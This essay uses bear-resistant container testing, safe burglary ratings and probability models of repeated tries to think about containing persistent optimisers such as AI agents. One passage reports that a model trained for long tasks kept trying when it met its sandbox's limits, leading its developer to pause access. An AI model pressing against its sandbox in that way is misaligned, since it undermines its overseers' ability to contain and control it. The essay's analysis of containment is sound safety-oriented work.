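# What wildlife-resistant containers show about containing persistent optimisers

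## Bears, food containers and the problem of an adversary that keeps trying

A bear-resistant container is a canister, cooler, bin, locker or dumpster built so that a bear has to work hard to reach the food or garbage inside, and usually fails. Campers, householders and park staff in North America use them against black bears and grizzlies, the continent's brown bears. The Interagency Grizzly Bear Committee, a body of US federal and state agencies formed in 1983 to help grizzly populations recover, lists nearly 500 certified products from more than 100 makers. To be certified, many of those products had to withstand up to an hour of attack by captive grizzlies. The containers are a well-documented example of a barrier that has to hold against something that keeps trying, and people who build restricted computing environments for AI systems now face a version of the same problem.

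### Why a bear comes back

A researcher told Inside Science that bears in California's Yosemite National Park took to human food because it is high in calories and takes little effort to get. A bear that has found some tends to look for more in the same sort of place. Wildlife managers call such a bear food-conditioned. *Changing the narrative on human–bear conflicts by standardizing bear management terms* (Lackey, Telesco and colleagues, 2025) gives the current definition: the bear has learned to associate people, their activities, the places they use or their food storage receptacles with human food, because it has repeatedly got such food without any serious bad consequence. A cooler that gave way once can become a sign of food to that bear, so a failed container may do harm beyond the loss of the food inside.

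Food conditioning is easy to confuse with habituation, which is only the fading of a bear's reaction to people. Hopkins, Herrero and colleagues (2010) distinguish the two in *A proposed lexicon of terms and concepts for human–bear management*, using cases from national parks. Some habituated bears in the Rocky Mountains graze beside roads and ignore the traffic, but may never have eaten human food. In Yellowstone and the Great Smoky Mountains, some food-conditioned bears apparently remain wary of people, entering empty campsites at night to search the ground for scraps and leaving before anyone sees them. Food-conditioned bears matter most for container design because they seek out human food, and each meal they find strengthens the habit.

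Once the habit is strong, very little changes it. Hopkins and colleagues report that many agencies have given up moving bears to remote country because most of them come back. Staff in Yosemite instead tried punishing four bears that were both habituated and food-conditioned. They used deterrents (a class that includes rubber buckshot and bean bags) nearly every time one of the bears approached a place that people used. Each treatment lasted an average of 168 consecutive hours, or one week, and the bears kept approaching. The evidence is weak because it comes from unpublished data on four animals, but few programmes have applied deterrents that consistently.

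Park staff often end up killing bears that have learned to seek food from people. National Parks Traveler's *Bear Euthanized After Seeking Food From Humans In Glacier National Park* describes the behaviour as irreversible and killing as the typical outcome. In September 2026 staff at Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming killed a black bear that had fed several times on what visitors left behind. By then it was unusually hard to scare away and was coming closer and closer to people, according to ABC News' *Bear euthanized in Grand Teton after being food-conditioned by visitors* (2026). Such bears can endanger people. In July 2026 a black bear in Wyoming's Bighorn National Forest tried to enter two tents with campers inside. Staff killed it later that month, when it returned to a camp where it had been getting food for several nights, according to the Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *Black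 bear that tried to enter campers’ tents* (2026). Lackey and colleagues want their profession to drop the terms "problem bear" and "nuisance bear", arguing that they blame the animal and leave out the people who provided the food.

For decades, visitors to Yellowstone gathered at night to watch bears feed in the park's garbage dumps. Bears injured an average of 48 people a year from 1931 to 1969, according to the National Park Service's *History of Bear Management*. A programme that began in 1960 introduced bear-proof garbage cans and a strict ban on feeding bears but left the dumps open, and injuries fell only slightly, to about 45 a year. In 1970 the park began closing the dumps, converted every garbage can to a bear-proof design and enforced the rules on feeding bears and storing food.

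In the first years, staff moved an average of 38 grizzlies and 23 black bears a year into the backcountry and removed another 12 grizzlies and 6 black bears a year from the population, because bears that had lost one source of food ranged more widely to find another. By the 2000s, injuries had fallen to about one a year, and property damage claims had dropped from 219 a year in the 1960s to 15. Staff were removing about one black bear every three years, where they had once removed 33 a year. The decline can't be attributed to containers alone, because the park changed several things at once. The 1960s suggest that bear-resistant garbage cans do little while bears can still feed at an open dump nearby.

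### The containers and who requires them

The lightest kind is the backpacking canister, a hard-sided food container that a hiker carries in a pack. Since 2005, New York State has required one for overnight camping in the Eastern High Peaks of the Adirondack Mountains from 1 April to 30 November. Campers without one can be fined up to $250. Hikers there used to hang their food from trees, but the local bears learned to pull the bags down. This happened so often that the state introduced the canister rule, according to *A Bear Can* (2026), an article from the Adirondack Mountain Club, which sells a canister for $79.

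Coolers are for people who travel by car or raft. A certified cooler counts as bear-resistant only while its owner keeps it locked with a padlock, a carabiner or nuts and bolts. Wheeled bins, or garbage carts, stand at the kerb outside houses. The lid of a fully automated bin must stay shut when a bear turns the bin over but fall open when a garbage truck does. Steel food lockers stand in campgrounds, where campers store their food and coolers while they are away. Businesses, apartment buildings and parks use dumpsters, commonly of two to eight cubic yards. The Interagency Grizzly Bear Committee's *Bear-Resistant Products Testing Program* (2026) also has categories for soft-sided food bags, composters and the boxes that packhorses carry.

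The committee certifies products, but land managers decide who must use them. Their rules vary, though many managers adopt the committee's list. On most public land, a camper with an uncertified container can still comply by locking it in a hard-sided vehicle, hanging it ten feet up and four feet from anything climbable, or putting it inside a working electric fence. Some residential areas require homeowners to secure garbage cans at the street against bears. Rules tend to follow incidents with bears. Owen's *Bear Management in Denali* traces the present effort on food storage and visitor education at Denali National Park in Alaska to a peak of incidents in 1982, after a paved road had brought in more people.

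According to the National Park Service's *Habituated and food-conditioned black bear killed in Yellowstone National Park* (2025), Yellowstone provides food lockers in every campground and either a food storage pole or a bear-resistant box at each of its 293 backcountry campsites, and it tells campers to use the pole or box whenever they are not cooking or eating. The bear in that title had climbed a pole and torn down bags that the campers had hung properly.

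Certification means only that a product has met a minimum standard for the effort a grizzly must spend to get at the contents. The Interagency Grizzly Bear Committee expressly declines to call anything "bear-proof", and its caution is justified. The National Park Service's *Food-conditioned grizzly bear trapped and killed in Yellowstone National Park* (2025) describes how a 400-pound grizzly began overturning 800-pound bear-resistant dumpsters in the spring of 2025, and how staff killed it in May. Such cases are rare, and the park had last killed a grizzly in a management action in 2017.

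### Terms that cover both bears and machines

An *adversary* is anything that tries to get through a barrier, whether or not it understands the barrier or means any harm. A toddler working at the cap of a medicine bottle is an adversary in this sense.

An *optimiser* is a process that searches, with or without understanding, for actions or designs that score better on some measure. Someone who turns an unfamiliar shower tap back and forth until the water is comfortable is optimising, and need not understand the plumbing. A bear at a cooler is an optimiser as well as an adversary if it repeats whatever seems to bring the food nearer.

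*Containment* means keeping something on one side of a barrier, whether inside or outside. A food canister keeps bears out, while a *sandbox*, the restricted computing environment in which developers run an AI system, keeps the system in.

*Persistence* is how long, or how many times, an adversary keeps trying without success, as a cat might at a closed bedroom door. A *breach* is the failure of the barrier. In a test, that means an opening or damage that meets the test's definition of failure. In ordinary use, it means any entry, such as a mouse chewing into a cereal box.

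### Accident, search and understanding

The demands on a barrier depend a great deal on what is on the other side of it. A dumpster in a car park faces accidental threats, such as wind that rocks it and rust that weakens a hinge. Neither seeks out its weak points, so an engineer can estimate the loads, add a margin and expect the dumpster to last.

A bear searches for a way into a container by trying many things, and it doesn't need to understand how the container works. It bites, claws, pounds, rolls and flips the container, and if a corner gives a little, it can work on that corner next. Wind might not break a weak point in twenty years, but a bear can direct most of its effort there, and the longer it keeps trying, the more chances it has to find such a point.

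A person can look at the latch on a bear-resistant container and open the lid. An opponent that understands the barrier hardly has to search, and strength hardly matters. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham, describes designing against such an opponent. Its subject is cryptographic protocols, exchanges of perhaps two to five messages by which machines identify each other and authenticate transactions. Ordinary engineering deals with what Anderson and Needham call Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. Satan's computer is a network that an enemy controls, where the answers can be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

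In one of their cases, a large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the mainframes were busy overnight. A criminal with a card-writing machine discovered that nothing tied the PIN to the account number. Without breaking the encryption, he could change the account number on his own card to somebody else's, type in his own PIN and take the victim's money. He did this, and then taught other criminals how to do it.

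Mistakes like this can go unnoticed for years. Researchers took twelve years to notice a serious flaw in one published protocol and seventeen to notice one in another, which Needham had helped to design, even though both protocols were only a few lines long. Random faults on the line would almost never have produced either attack, because each one depends on somebody reusing a genuine message where its author never meant it to go.

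A bear falls somewhere between Murphy (blind chance) and Satan (an intelligent opponent), and it can be hard to tell which it is closer to. Yellowstone's bear biologist, Kerry Gunther, said of the dumpster-tipping grizzly that a bear occasionally "outsmarts us". Perhaps it did, but a strong animal could also find that method by shoving dumpsters until one went over. The distinction is blurred for people too, because those who could understand a barrier often don't bother. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management. That is some reason to think that a barrier built to defeat blind searching is worth having even against an intelligent opponent, though not that it is enough.

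A bear test measures how well a container withstands repeated attempts to find a way in. What does a container that passes show about containing optimisers, and does the lesson still hold when the optimiser is a capable *AI agent*? An AI agent is an AI model that takes many actions in succession, with tools, towards a goal. A capable one may be able to persist as a bear does and also understand how the latch works, as a person does. The question matters in 2026 because OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks often kept trying when it met the limits of its sandbox, where earlier models had stopped, and that the company paused access to it.

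## What an hour of attack by captive bears proves

The Interagency Grizzly Bear Committee (IGBC) revised its rules for the hour-long test with captive bears in April 2026. Under its *Bear-Resistant Products Testing Program Testing Protocol* (2026), the committee tests only one unit of each model, which the maker submits. The unit can be a prototype, but a plastic one must already have its final materials and construction. Coolers must arrive with their locks, and a cooler fails before the bear test if its lock is loose enough to let the lid rise a quarter of an inch.

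### How the hour works

Staff first photograph the container, check that it closes and locks properly, and look for sharp edges or loose parts that could hurt a bear. They also turn fully automated garbage carts upside down and tumble them along the ground to check that the lids stay shut.

Staff then put food or something scented inside the container and smear a little honey, peanut butter or fish oil on the outside, at seams, gaps and latches. The smears lead the bears to these places, where the container is most likely to fail. The Wildlife Management Institute's *Conducting Captive Black Bear-Resistant Product Testing* (2022), a manual for zoos that run a related test with black bears, recommends food that rattles when the container rolls, such as dog kibble or apples. It also recommends only about a tablespoon of bait on the outside, because with more than that the bears spend their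 time licking.

The container then goes into an enclosure at either the Grizzly & Wolf Discovery Center in West Yellowstone, Montana, or Washington State University's Bear Center in Pullman. Several grizzlies of different sizes and levels of experience usually work on it. The clock runs only during *contact time*, which IGBC defines as biting, clawing, pounding, rolling, flipping, compressing, chewing or scratching. Sliding the container along the ground and excessive licking don't count, and the clock stops if a bear takes the container into the water.

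Staff can time the black bear test with the camera by pausing the recording whenever the bear walks away. The manual advises them to keep filming past 60 minutes in case a reviewer later disallows some of the footage. Recording an hour of contact can therefore take much longer than 60 minutes. One cooler at West Yellowstone still needed 20 more minutes of contact on its second day in the enclosure.

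The definition of a breach depends on the product. A backpacking canister fails if a gap, tear or hole of a quarter of an inch (6 mm) or more appears at any time, and the same limit applies to food sacks, horse panniers and small metal boxes. A hole in a cooler counts only if it goes through the inner layer, so a cooler can pass with a badly torn outer shell. Garbage carts may have holes of up to an inch, but their hinges, seams and lids must not tear, bend or break, and the cart must still work after the hour. A fully automated cart also has to open for a garbage truck at least four times out of five.

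For most containers, IGBC counts a quarter-inch hole as a failure, even though a bear can't eat much through one. This makes the hour a somewhat harder test than it sounds.

### When drawings replace the bears

Bears soon lose interest in heavy steel, so IGBC mostly certifies dumpsters, food lockers and garbage enclosures by *technical evaluation*. The maker sends mechanical drawings, photographs and a list of materials, and staff compare them with standard criteria. To write the criteria, IGBC reviewed more than ten years of tests with captive grizzlies and identified what the metal products that kept the bears out had in common.

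The body must be made of at least 14-gauge sheet steel (a little under 2 mm thick), with tight welds and reinforced edges on the main lid. The gap can't exceed half an inch around that lid, or a quarter of an inch around the doors of units that people empty by hand. Latch rods have to be long enough to stay engaged when the body flexes, and the latch has to be out of reach of paws, claws, tongues and teeth.

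A technical evaluation predicts that a box will hold because it resembles boxes that held. This is reasonable for a plain steel locker but less reliable for anything new, and IGBC's *Arrange to Have a Product Tested* explains that a product with a new design or feature may still be tested with bears. The criteria also reflect the weaknesses that earlier bears looked for. For dumpsters, they concentrate on lid gaps and latches, but a grizzly in Yellowstone tipped dumpsters over instead.

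Staff can also use technical evaluation to complete a test when bears lose interest in a lightweight metal box before the hour is up. They compare the box with the criteria, so some certificates are based on less than 60 minutes of contact. The black bear programme requires at least 45 minutes of contact before staff can do this, while IGBC sets no minimum.

A certificate covers only the version that IGBC tested. If the maker changes anything except the colour, the result is no longer valid and the product will probably need a new test. IGBC's examples include new materials, new dimensions, a new mould and a hinge or latch in a different place. The rule makes sense against an adversary that concentrates on the weakest point, because moving a hinge may create a weak point that the original hour of attack didn't test. For the same reason, a product that owners can extend with extra modules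 is certified only in the configuration that passed.

Enforcement depends largely on makers' honesty. Makers must confirm that they still build their products to the original specifications. If they don't confirm this, the IGBC moves the products to a separate list but still counts them as certified (IGBC, 2026). When Outdoor Life's *How Are Bear Cans Tested?* described the Discovery Center's work, the center had not been retesting products, even those approved decades earlier, though it was considering surprise retests. The June 2026 list includes a campsite food locker with a certificate from May 2005.

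### From dropped weights to live bears

The first containers called bear-resistant, in the 1980s, were government-owned metal boxes with heavy latches. IGBC wrote its first test protocol in 1989, and companies began seeking certification for commercial products during the 1990s. Some tests at that time were mechanical. Staff dropped a 100-pound weight on a container to imitate a grizzly's body slam, and pressed a conical metal point called a penetrometer into the wall to imitate a tooth.

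In the early 2000s the IGBC began testing products on captive bears under consistent rules, and far fewer passed. Randy Gravatt, who coordinated container testing at the Discovery Center, told Outdoor Life that only about 10% passed at first. In his view, makers had no idea how strong, food-driven or smart bears were. The pass rate later rose to 60% or even 65%, then dropped below 50%.

The mechanical tests treated a bear as a load, like wind. A falling weight applies one kind of force to a spot the tester chose. The bears at the Discovery Center wedge a canister between rocks for leverage, stand on a cooler to hold it still while they push at the lid, or pump up and down on a container with both front paws until something cracks. An engineer could build a machine to imitate any of these after seeing a bear do it, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones to imitate.

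For a long time the programme reported how many minutes each product had lasted, and a maker could advertise that its product had survived 10, 20, 30 or 60. Scott Jackson, who worked on the programme for the US Forest Service, described in Boulder Weekly's *The grizzly gear testers* how this became a single pass mark. Staff noticed that a product that lasted more than 30 minutes would almost always reach 40 and 50, and that if it lasted more than 60, the bears would almost always lose interest before they got in, so 60 minutes seemed long enough for the test.

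The change made the certificate easier to understand but less informative. A cooler that fails after seven minutes (once the bears' record for a cooler) now gets the same result as one that fails after 59. A canister that was about to split at the end of the hour gets the same certificate as one with a few scratches. Staff still write down the time of each breach, and IGBC will tell anyone who asks how a product it has tested performed, but few shoppers are likely to ask.

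### How many products pass

Patti Sowka, the programme's coordinator, reported in *IGBC Bear-Resistant Products Testing Program* (2025) that 22 of the 49 products tested in 2025 passed (45%). A year earlier, IGBC (2024) reported that 9 of 30 passed (30%).

| Product | Passed in 2024 | Passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coolers | 3 of 15 | 12 of 28 |
| Hard-sided backpacking canisters | 2 of 2 | 1 of 6 |
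| Soft backpacking sacks | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| Garbage carts | 1 of 3 | none tested |
| Metal garbage can enclosures | 0 of 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Panniers | none tested | 2 of 2 |
| Everything else | 2 of 7 | 0 of 1 |

The overall pass rate for a year depends heavily on which products makers submit. Without the metal enclosures, the 2025 pass rate would have been 15 of 42, or 36%. The enclosures' high pass rate isn't surprising, because they can qualify by technical evaluation and a maker can check its drawings against the published dimensions before paying a fee. The canister sample is too small to be reliable, since 1 pass out of 6 is statistically compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

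One enclosure, the CitiBin, passed only on its third test. The 2025 figures show no failed enclosures, so either the first two tests took place in an earlier year or the count records only final outcomes. If it records only final outcomes, the 45% slightly overstates how well designs do in their first test. Sowka puts the first-time pass rate at 30% to 50%.

Makers have reasons to present the test as severe. BearVault's *Yes, Our Canisters Are Really Tested on Bears* says that over 95% of tested products fail, but the programme's figures are all lower. About 55% failed in 2025 and 70% in 2024, and even in the first years of live testing the failure rate was about 90%, by Gravatt's account. BearVault's canisters did pass, which is a respectable achievement even at these lower failure rates.

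### What one pass implies

Suppose a canister has the same chance λ of giving way in every minute of contact, whatever has happened to it before. The probability that it survives t minutes is then e^(−λt), and its mean time to breach is 1/λ minutes.

A canister with breach rate λ per minute survives the hour with probability e^(−60λ). This probability is 5% when λ = −ln 0.05 / 60, or about 0.05 per minute, which is a mean time to breach of about 20 minutes. Surviving the hour therefore rules out a mean below about 20 minutes at 95% confidence, but not a mean of 30 minutes or an hour.

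| Mean time to breach | Chance of surviving 60 minutes |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2% |
| 20 minutes | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 14% |
| 1 hour | 37% |
| 2 hours | 61% |
| 10 hours | 90% |

Surviving an hour of attack by captive bears proves much less about a canister than most buyers would guess. A canister that lasts an hour on average passes more than a third of the time, so a pass doesn't show that bears usually need more than an hour to get in.

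The lower limit on the mean time to breach is roughly a third of the total contact time without a breach. A product that earned its certificate after 45 minutes would therefore have a lower limit of only 15 minutes. To show a mean of at least ten hours, a maker would need about 30 hours of contact without a breach, for instance from 30 units that each survived the full hour. The programme collected $45,363 in testing fees in 2025, or about $930 per product, so 30 tests at that price would cost roughly $28,000 for a single model.

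Some containers have been tested for longer. BearVault's *Bear Testing* describes how a 560-pound black bear called Fisher took eight minutes to tear into an early version of its canister at California's Folsom Zoo in May 2003. The company strengthened the design and brought it back in July. Fisher gave up after 24 hours, and a second large bear failed to open the canister in another 24. These figures count time in the enclosure, not time in contact with the canister, and the account is the maker's own. Still, if the bears spent even a tenth of that time attacking the canister, the lower bound on the mean would be about an hour and a half.

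The chance that a certified product is good also depends on which designs makers submit, so the 95% shouldn't be read as that chance. If half of all designs were weak, with a mean time to breach of 20 minutes, and half were strong, with a mean of ten hours, about 48% would pass, and about 5% of certified products would be weak. If the weak half instead had a mean of one hour, 64% would pass, and 29% of certified products would be weak. These numbers are invented, but they show that a higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean buyers get better products.

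### Where the constant rate breaks down

Jackson's recollection suggests that the calculation underestimates products that pass. If "almost always" means that 95% of the products that lasted 30 minutes went on to last 50, their breach rate over those 20 minutes was about 0.0026 per minute. At that rate, the mean time to breach would be about six and a half hours.

This is probably because designs differ a great deal. Gravatt has seen canisters fail in 15 seconds. Weak designs fail early, so those still intact at half an hour are mostly strong. But the bears may also try less hard as the hour goes on. If so, the later minutes are weaker evidence than the earlier ones, and failures would become rarer even if the surviving products were no stronger. Jackson gives no counts, so we can't tell which effect matters more.

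Wear has the opposite effect. A canister whose plastic wall always takes 70 minutes to chew through would pass every hour-long test, but fail whenever a bear kept at it for ten minutes longer. For a new container, wear hardly alters the 20-minute bound, which falls to about 19 minutes if the breach rate can only rise with time. But wear makes it unsafe to extrapolate beyond the hour, since, as Jackson put it, bears can chew through just about anything if they have enough time. It is also unsafe to extrapolate to a second attack on the same container, because a canister that has already lost half the thickness of its wall is no longer in the condition that IGBC tested.

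Sunlight and temperature changes also weaken plastic, and Gravatt recommends replacing canisters every five to seven years. IGBC tests only one unit, so the result doesn't show how much units vary. If one canister in fifty leaves the factory with a thin wall, the test will probably miss it.

A certificate is based on more than the one-hour test, however. Staff have inspected the closure, and IGBC reviews the test results and product information before it issues a certification number. Many products also resemble designs that have already withstood bears. If five similar coolers have each survived the hour, that is some evidence that a sixth is bear-resistant too, though its strength depends on how similar the coolers are.

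Field use could add a lot more evidence. An earlier programme in California, the Sierra Interagency Black Bear Group, gave canisters conditional approval after tests with captive bears, then let backpackers use them in the parks while a biologist checked how they performed. BearVault's canister got conditional approval in October 2003 and full approval after a year of field use. IGBC has no such trial period, though it can withdraw a certificate after failures in the field.

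Field reports are hard to turn into a breach rate because people tend to report the attacks that succeed. A bear that bats a canister around for ten minutes and wanders off may leave only a few scratches. Without a count of failed attacks, ten reported breaches could mean that the design is bad or just that it is very widely used.

### Who the attackers represent

The test bears are probably better at opening containers than most wild bears. Most arrived at the Discovery Center as cubs of six to eight months, after their mothers had been killed or taken away. Gravatt started training them at about that age by leaving a cooler of fish, peanut butter and honey in the enclosure once a week, locked with zip ties and open at one corner. After two or three months, a cub had learned that coolers were worth the effort.

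A few of the bears arrived with experience of getting human food. Staff in Whitefish, Montana, had moved a female called Spirit five times because she kept getting into it and was teaching her cubs to do the same.

The Discovery Center excluded its biggest bear, Sam, from the tests. Sam was an Alaskan brown bear who weighed more than 1,000 pounds and had uprooted trees in the enclosure. Staff considered his strength untypical of grizzlies in the 48 contiguous states, which are smaller. Excluding him was sensible because IGBC tests products mainly for public land in those states, and containers that could withstand him might be too heavy to carry. However, the certificate is poor evidence that a container would withstand the largest bears in Alaska.

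The test bears are therefore unusually skilled but of roughly normal strength. They will probably expose a poor latch, but they may miss a weakness that shows only under the weight of an exceptionally heavy animal.

The number of bears matters as well as the number of minutes. Some bears might know a trick that opens a particular canister in seconds, while others would not find it in a week. An hour shared among a few bears that don't know the trick is then weak evidence about the ones that do. If six bears, treated as a random sample of grizzlies, all fail to open a canister, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 39% of grizzlies could open it. The evidence is stronger than that because the six have had far more practice than a random sample would, but we don't know how much stronger.

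Practice also means the test has no fixed difficulty. Sowka told Outdoor Life that the bears learn from watching each other. The pass rate fell from its peak of 60% or 65%, perhaps because the bears had improved or because newer companies were sending in worse products. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects. Either way, a canister that passed in 2005 and one that passed in 2025 did not face the same attackers. The protocol also lets testing staff choose the bears and decide when a test has been adequate.

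For years land managers also relied on IGBC's results in places that have only black bears, reasoning that whatever stops a grizzly will stop a smaller bear. That is plausible as far as strength goes, but nobody knows whether the two species open containers differently, according to the Wildlife Management Institute's *New Black Bear-Resistant Container and Toxicant Delivery Device Testing Program* (2023). The institute began testing with captive black bears in the autumn of 2022, partly because people in black bear country were buying cheaper products that had not been tested on live bears.

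### Burglars, safes and net working time

Safe makers have used similar timed tests for decades. The main American standard, UL 687 (ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes*, 2011), classifies safes by which tools they resist and for how long. A TL-15 safe has to withstand 15 minutes of attack with tools on its door and front face. A TXTL-60X6 safe, at the other end of UL's (2009) list, has to withstand 60 minutes of attack with tools, torches and explosives on its door and body.

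The minutes are *net working time*. The clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe, as the retailer Safe and Vault Store explains in *Burglary Ratings*. Like contact time, this keeps breaks taken by the testers or the bears from counting in the product's favour.

UL's testers know more about their target than a bear does, because they have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand. The retailer estimates that there are more than fifty ways to attack a safe and that the testers usually try only two or three, because they already know which are most promising. A bear may spend most of its hour on methods that can't work. Fifteen minutes of attack by UL's testers may therefore be a harder test, compared with what most burglars can do, than an hour of attack by a grizzly is, compared with what other grizzlies can do. The retailer says its own safecrackers, who open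 safes legally for customers, often need one to eight hours.

In *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004), Matt Blaze points out that burglary ratings for safes are not true lower bounds on the time a burglar needs, since somebody may invent a better tool or technique after the test. They aren't very meaningful as upper bounds either, because a burglar is unlikely to have conditions as good as a laboratory's. Blaze treats the ratings as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another.

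The same reasoning applies to IGBC's one-hour test. A wild bear could open a certified canister in a minute with a trick that no test bear has tried, or it might give up after five minutes because it lacks the test bears' training and there is no peanut butter smeared on the seams. Certification is good evidence that a canister is better than one that failed the test, but much weaker evidence of how long either will last on a particular night.

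Safe ratings give buyers more detail than IGBC's single pass mark. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* requires the safes and steel cabinets in which US companies keep tightly controlled drugs to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, surreptitious entry for 30 man-minutes and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours. A buyer can see that such a safe is rated to resist lock manipulation for much longer than force. IGBC's mark combines everything a bear does, so a buyer can't tell whether a container that passed has a strong wall and a mediocre latch or the reverse.

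Blaze also notes that time is the essence of the trade-off. For a safe, it's fairly clear that the delay is meant to give somebody a chance to notice the attack. The retailer's guide to insurance limits suggests keeping up to $200,000 in a TL-15 safe if there is a burglar alarm, but only $100,000 in the same safe if there isn't.

A campsite usually has no alarm and nobody coming to stop the bear. The Wildlife Management Institute says its test aims to find products that can deter a bear long enough that it moves on to easier, and preferably natural, food. An hour's resistance is very useful against a bear that normally gives up after ten minutes, but it may only delay a break-in by one that returns every night for a week.

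## How persistence differs from cleverness

A bear that comes back every night for a week is persistent, but it may spend the whole week pushing at the wrong side of the lid. Since persistence means continuing to try without success, only failures reveal it. If a bear opens a cooler in two minutes, we can't tell whether it would have given up after three or kept trying until morning.

The length of a visit and the number of visits both measure persistence, and an animal can score high on one and low on the other. Yosemite bears kept approaching even when staff punished them for a week at a time, while some captive test bears leave a container after five minutes.

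Persistence is easy to confuse with *strength*, which is how much an adversary can do in a single try. In *Innovation and behavioral flexibility in wild redfronted lemurs (Eulemur rufifrons)*, most of the animals that opened one puzzle box didn't use the intended technique. They slid it open as they had learned to do in an earlier task, but in the opposite direction, which took much more strength because there was no handle at that position. The study infers that these lemurs were very persistent and nimble. Perhaps they were, but a weaker lemur could have tried for just as long and failed to open the box.

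*Exploratory diversity* is the number of different actions an animal tries on an object, such as biting, digging and flipping. *Learning* is a change in what the animal does because of how earlier tries turned out. Washington State University's *WSU bears test products meant to confound their wild cousins* reports that Kio, a female grizzly at the university's Bear Center, took 30 minutes to break into her first test cooler, then 15, then 10, then 5. She clearly learned, but she may have been no more persistent at the end than at the beginning.

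*Understanding* a barrier means working out what will open it from how it works, without having to try first. Kio's times don't prove understanding, because a bear can get faster just by repeating what worked last time. Learning also doesn't reliably predict how well an animal solves new problems. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* compared perching birds' scores on several tests in captivity with how often their species invent new techniques in the wild. Scores on problem-solving tasks correlated with the rate of invention, but those on two tests of learning didn't.

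### What repetition adds up to

Suppose each try has the same chance p of getting through, whatever happened on the other tries. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after 10 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. For small p, this is almost the same calculation as for the constant breach rate in the hour-long bear test, with tries in place of minutes.

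Doubling the number of tries raises the overall chance of success about as much as doubling a small chance per try. A thousand clumsy tries, each with a 0.001 chance of working, give a 63% chance of at least one success, while ten skilful tries at 0.1 each give 65%. So persistence can make up for a lack of cleverness, provided that every try has some chance of working and that the chance stays the same.

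Real containers are not all equally likely to be broken into. Grizzlies at the Bear Center can break into an ordinary picnic cooler in two or three minutes, according to Washington State University, but Kio and another bear, Peeka, spent 20 minutes on a sturdier one and then lost interest. Suppose half of all containers are weak, with p = 0.01, and half are strong, with p = 0.0001.

| Tries at each container | Weak ones breached | Strong ones breached | All containers breached |
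|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% | 49% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 26% | 63% |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 98% |

The first 300 tries breach 49% of the containers, and the next 2,700 add only 14 percentage points. The average later try breaches about a thirtieth as many containers as the average early one, because nearly all the weak containers have already been breached. The adversary tries exactly as hard throughout, though somebody who saw only the totals might think its effort had dropped.

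An adversary with only one container to try can also learn from failing. Before the first try, its chance of success is about 0.5%. After 300 failures, the container is 95% likely to be one of the strong ones, and the chance that the next try works has fallen to about 0.06%. It is then sensible to leave and look for another container, so an animal that gives up isn't necessarily stupid.

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of tries. Many physical actions have a p of zero. A bolt that slides sideways won't open for an animal that pushes it inwards, however many times it pushes. The exception is damage that builds up, as when a bear chews the same corner until the plastic gives way.

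The range of actions an animal knows limits what persistence can achieve. Suppose an animal could do 20 things to a box and only one of them opens it. If the animal knows a random five of the 20 and picks among them at random, 20 tries give it about a 25% chance of opening the box. A thousand tries still give it 25%, because there is a 75% chance that the right action isn't one of the five. An animal that knows ten of the actions has a 44% chance after 20 tries.

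### Four searchers

Four imaginary adversaries illustrate the differences. The *random searcher* tries things at random for ever, with a 0.001 chance of success each time. The *repeater* starts with the same chance but repeats whatever seemed to help, so its chance rises by 0.001 after every failure. The *clever quitter* understands enough to have a 0.1 chance per try, but stops after ten tries. The *clever persister* has the same chance as the clever quitter but doesn't stop.

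| Chance of a breach within | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random searcher | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Repeater | 5% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| Clever quitter | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Clever persister | 65% | over 99% | nearly 100% |

The random searcher needs about 1,050 tries to catch up with the clever quitter. That takes less than 18 minutes at one try per second, but almost three years at one try per night. Whether persistence beats cleverness depends heavily on how much time and effort each try takes, and a computer program may need very little of either.

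The repeater understands the container no better than the random searcher does, yet within 100 tries it is about as dangerous as the clever persister. Its success depends on signs of progress that actually lead to a breach. If a wall flexes but never cracks, the repeater may keep pushing at it and do worse than an adversary that picks its actions at random.

The testers who rate burglary-resistant safes for UL are clever but not persistent. They have the blueprints, but they stop when the rated time is up. The criminal who altered the account number on his own bank card was closer to being both, since he carried on after his first success and taught others the method.

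The table probably overstates the clever persister's chances, because the persister's tries aren't really independent. Someone who has studied a latch and failed to open it ten times has probably misunderstood something, and the eleventh try may repeat the mistake. But a person who suspects this can study the latch again, which the random searcher can't do.

### Raccoons, hyenas and possums

Zoologists have tested which of these traits matter by giving wild animals locked boxes of food. *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving* (Stanton, Cooley-Ackermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in Laramie, Wyoming, that used a plywood box with 24 small doors. Each door had dog kibble and sardines behind it and opened when a raccoon slid a bolt to the right. A raccoon had to open at least three doors to count as having solved the box, so that opening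 one by accident wasn't enough.

Eight of 35 raccoons (23%) succeeded. The researchers tested whether age, sex, time spent working or exploratory diversity on the first visit predicted which ones. Their best model kept only exploratory diversity. Raccoons that tried more kinds of action were more likely to succeed (P = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 3% of the time).

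This is weaker evidence against persistence than it seems, because the researchers sorted working time into four bands, with the top one covering everything over 31 seconds. A raccoon that worked for 40 seconds counted the same as one that worked for 20 minutes. With only eight solvers, a moderate effect would have been hard to detect anyway.

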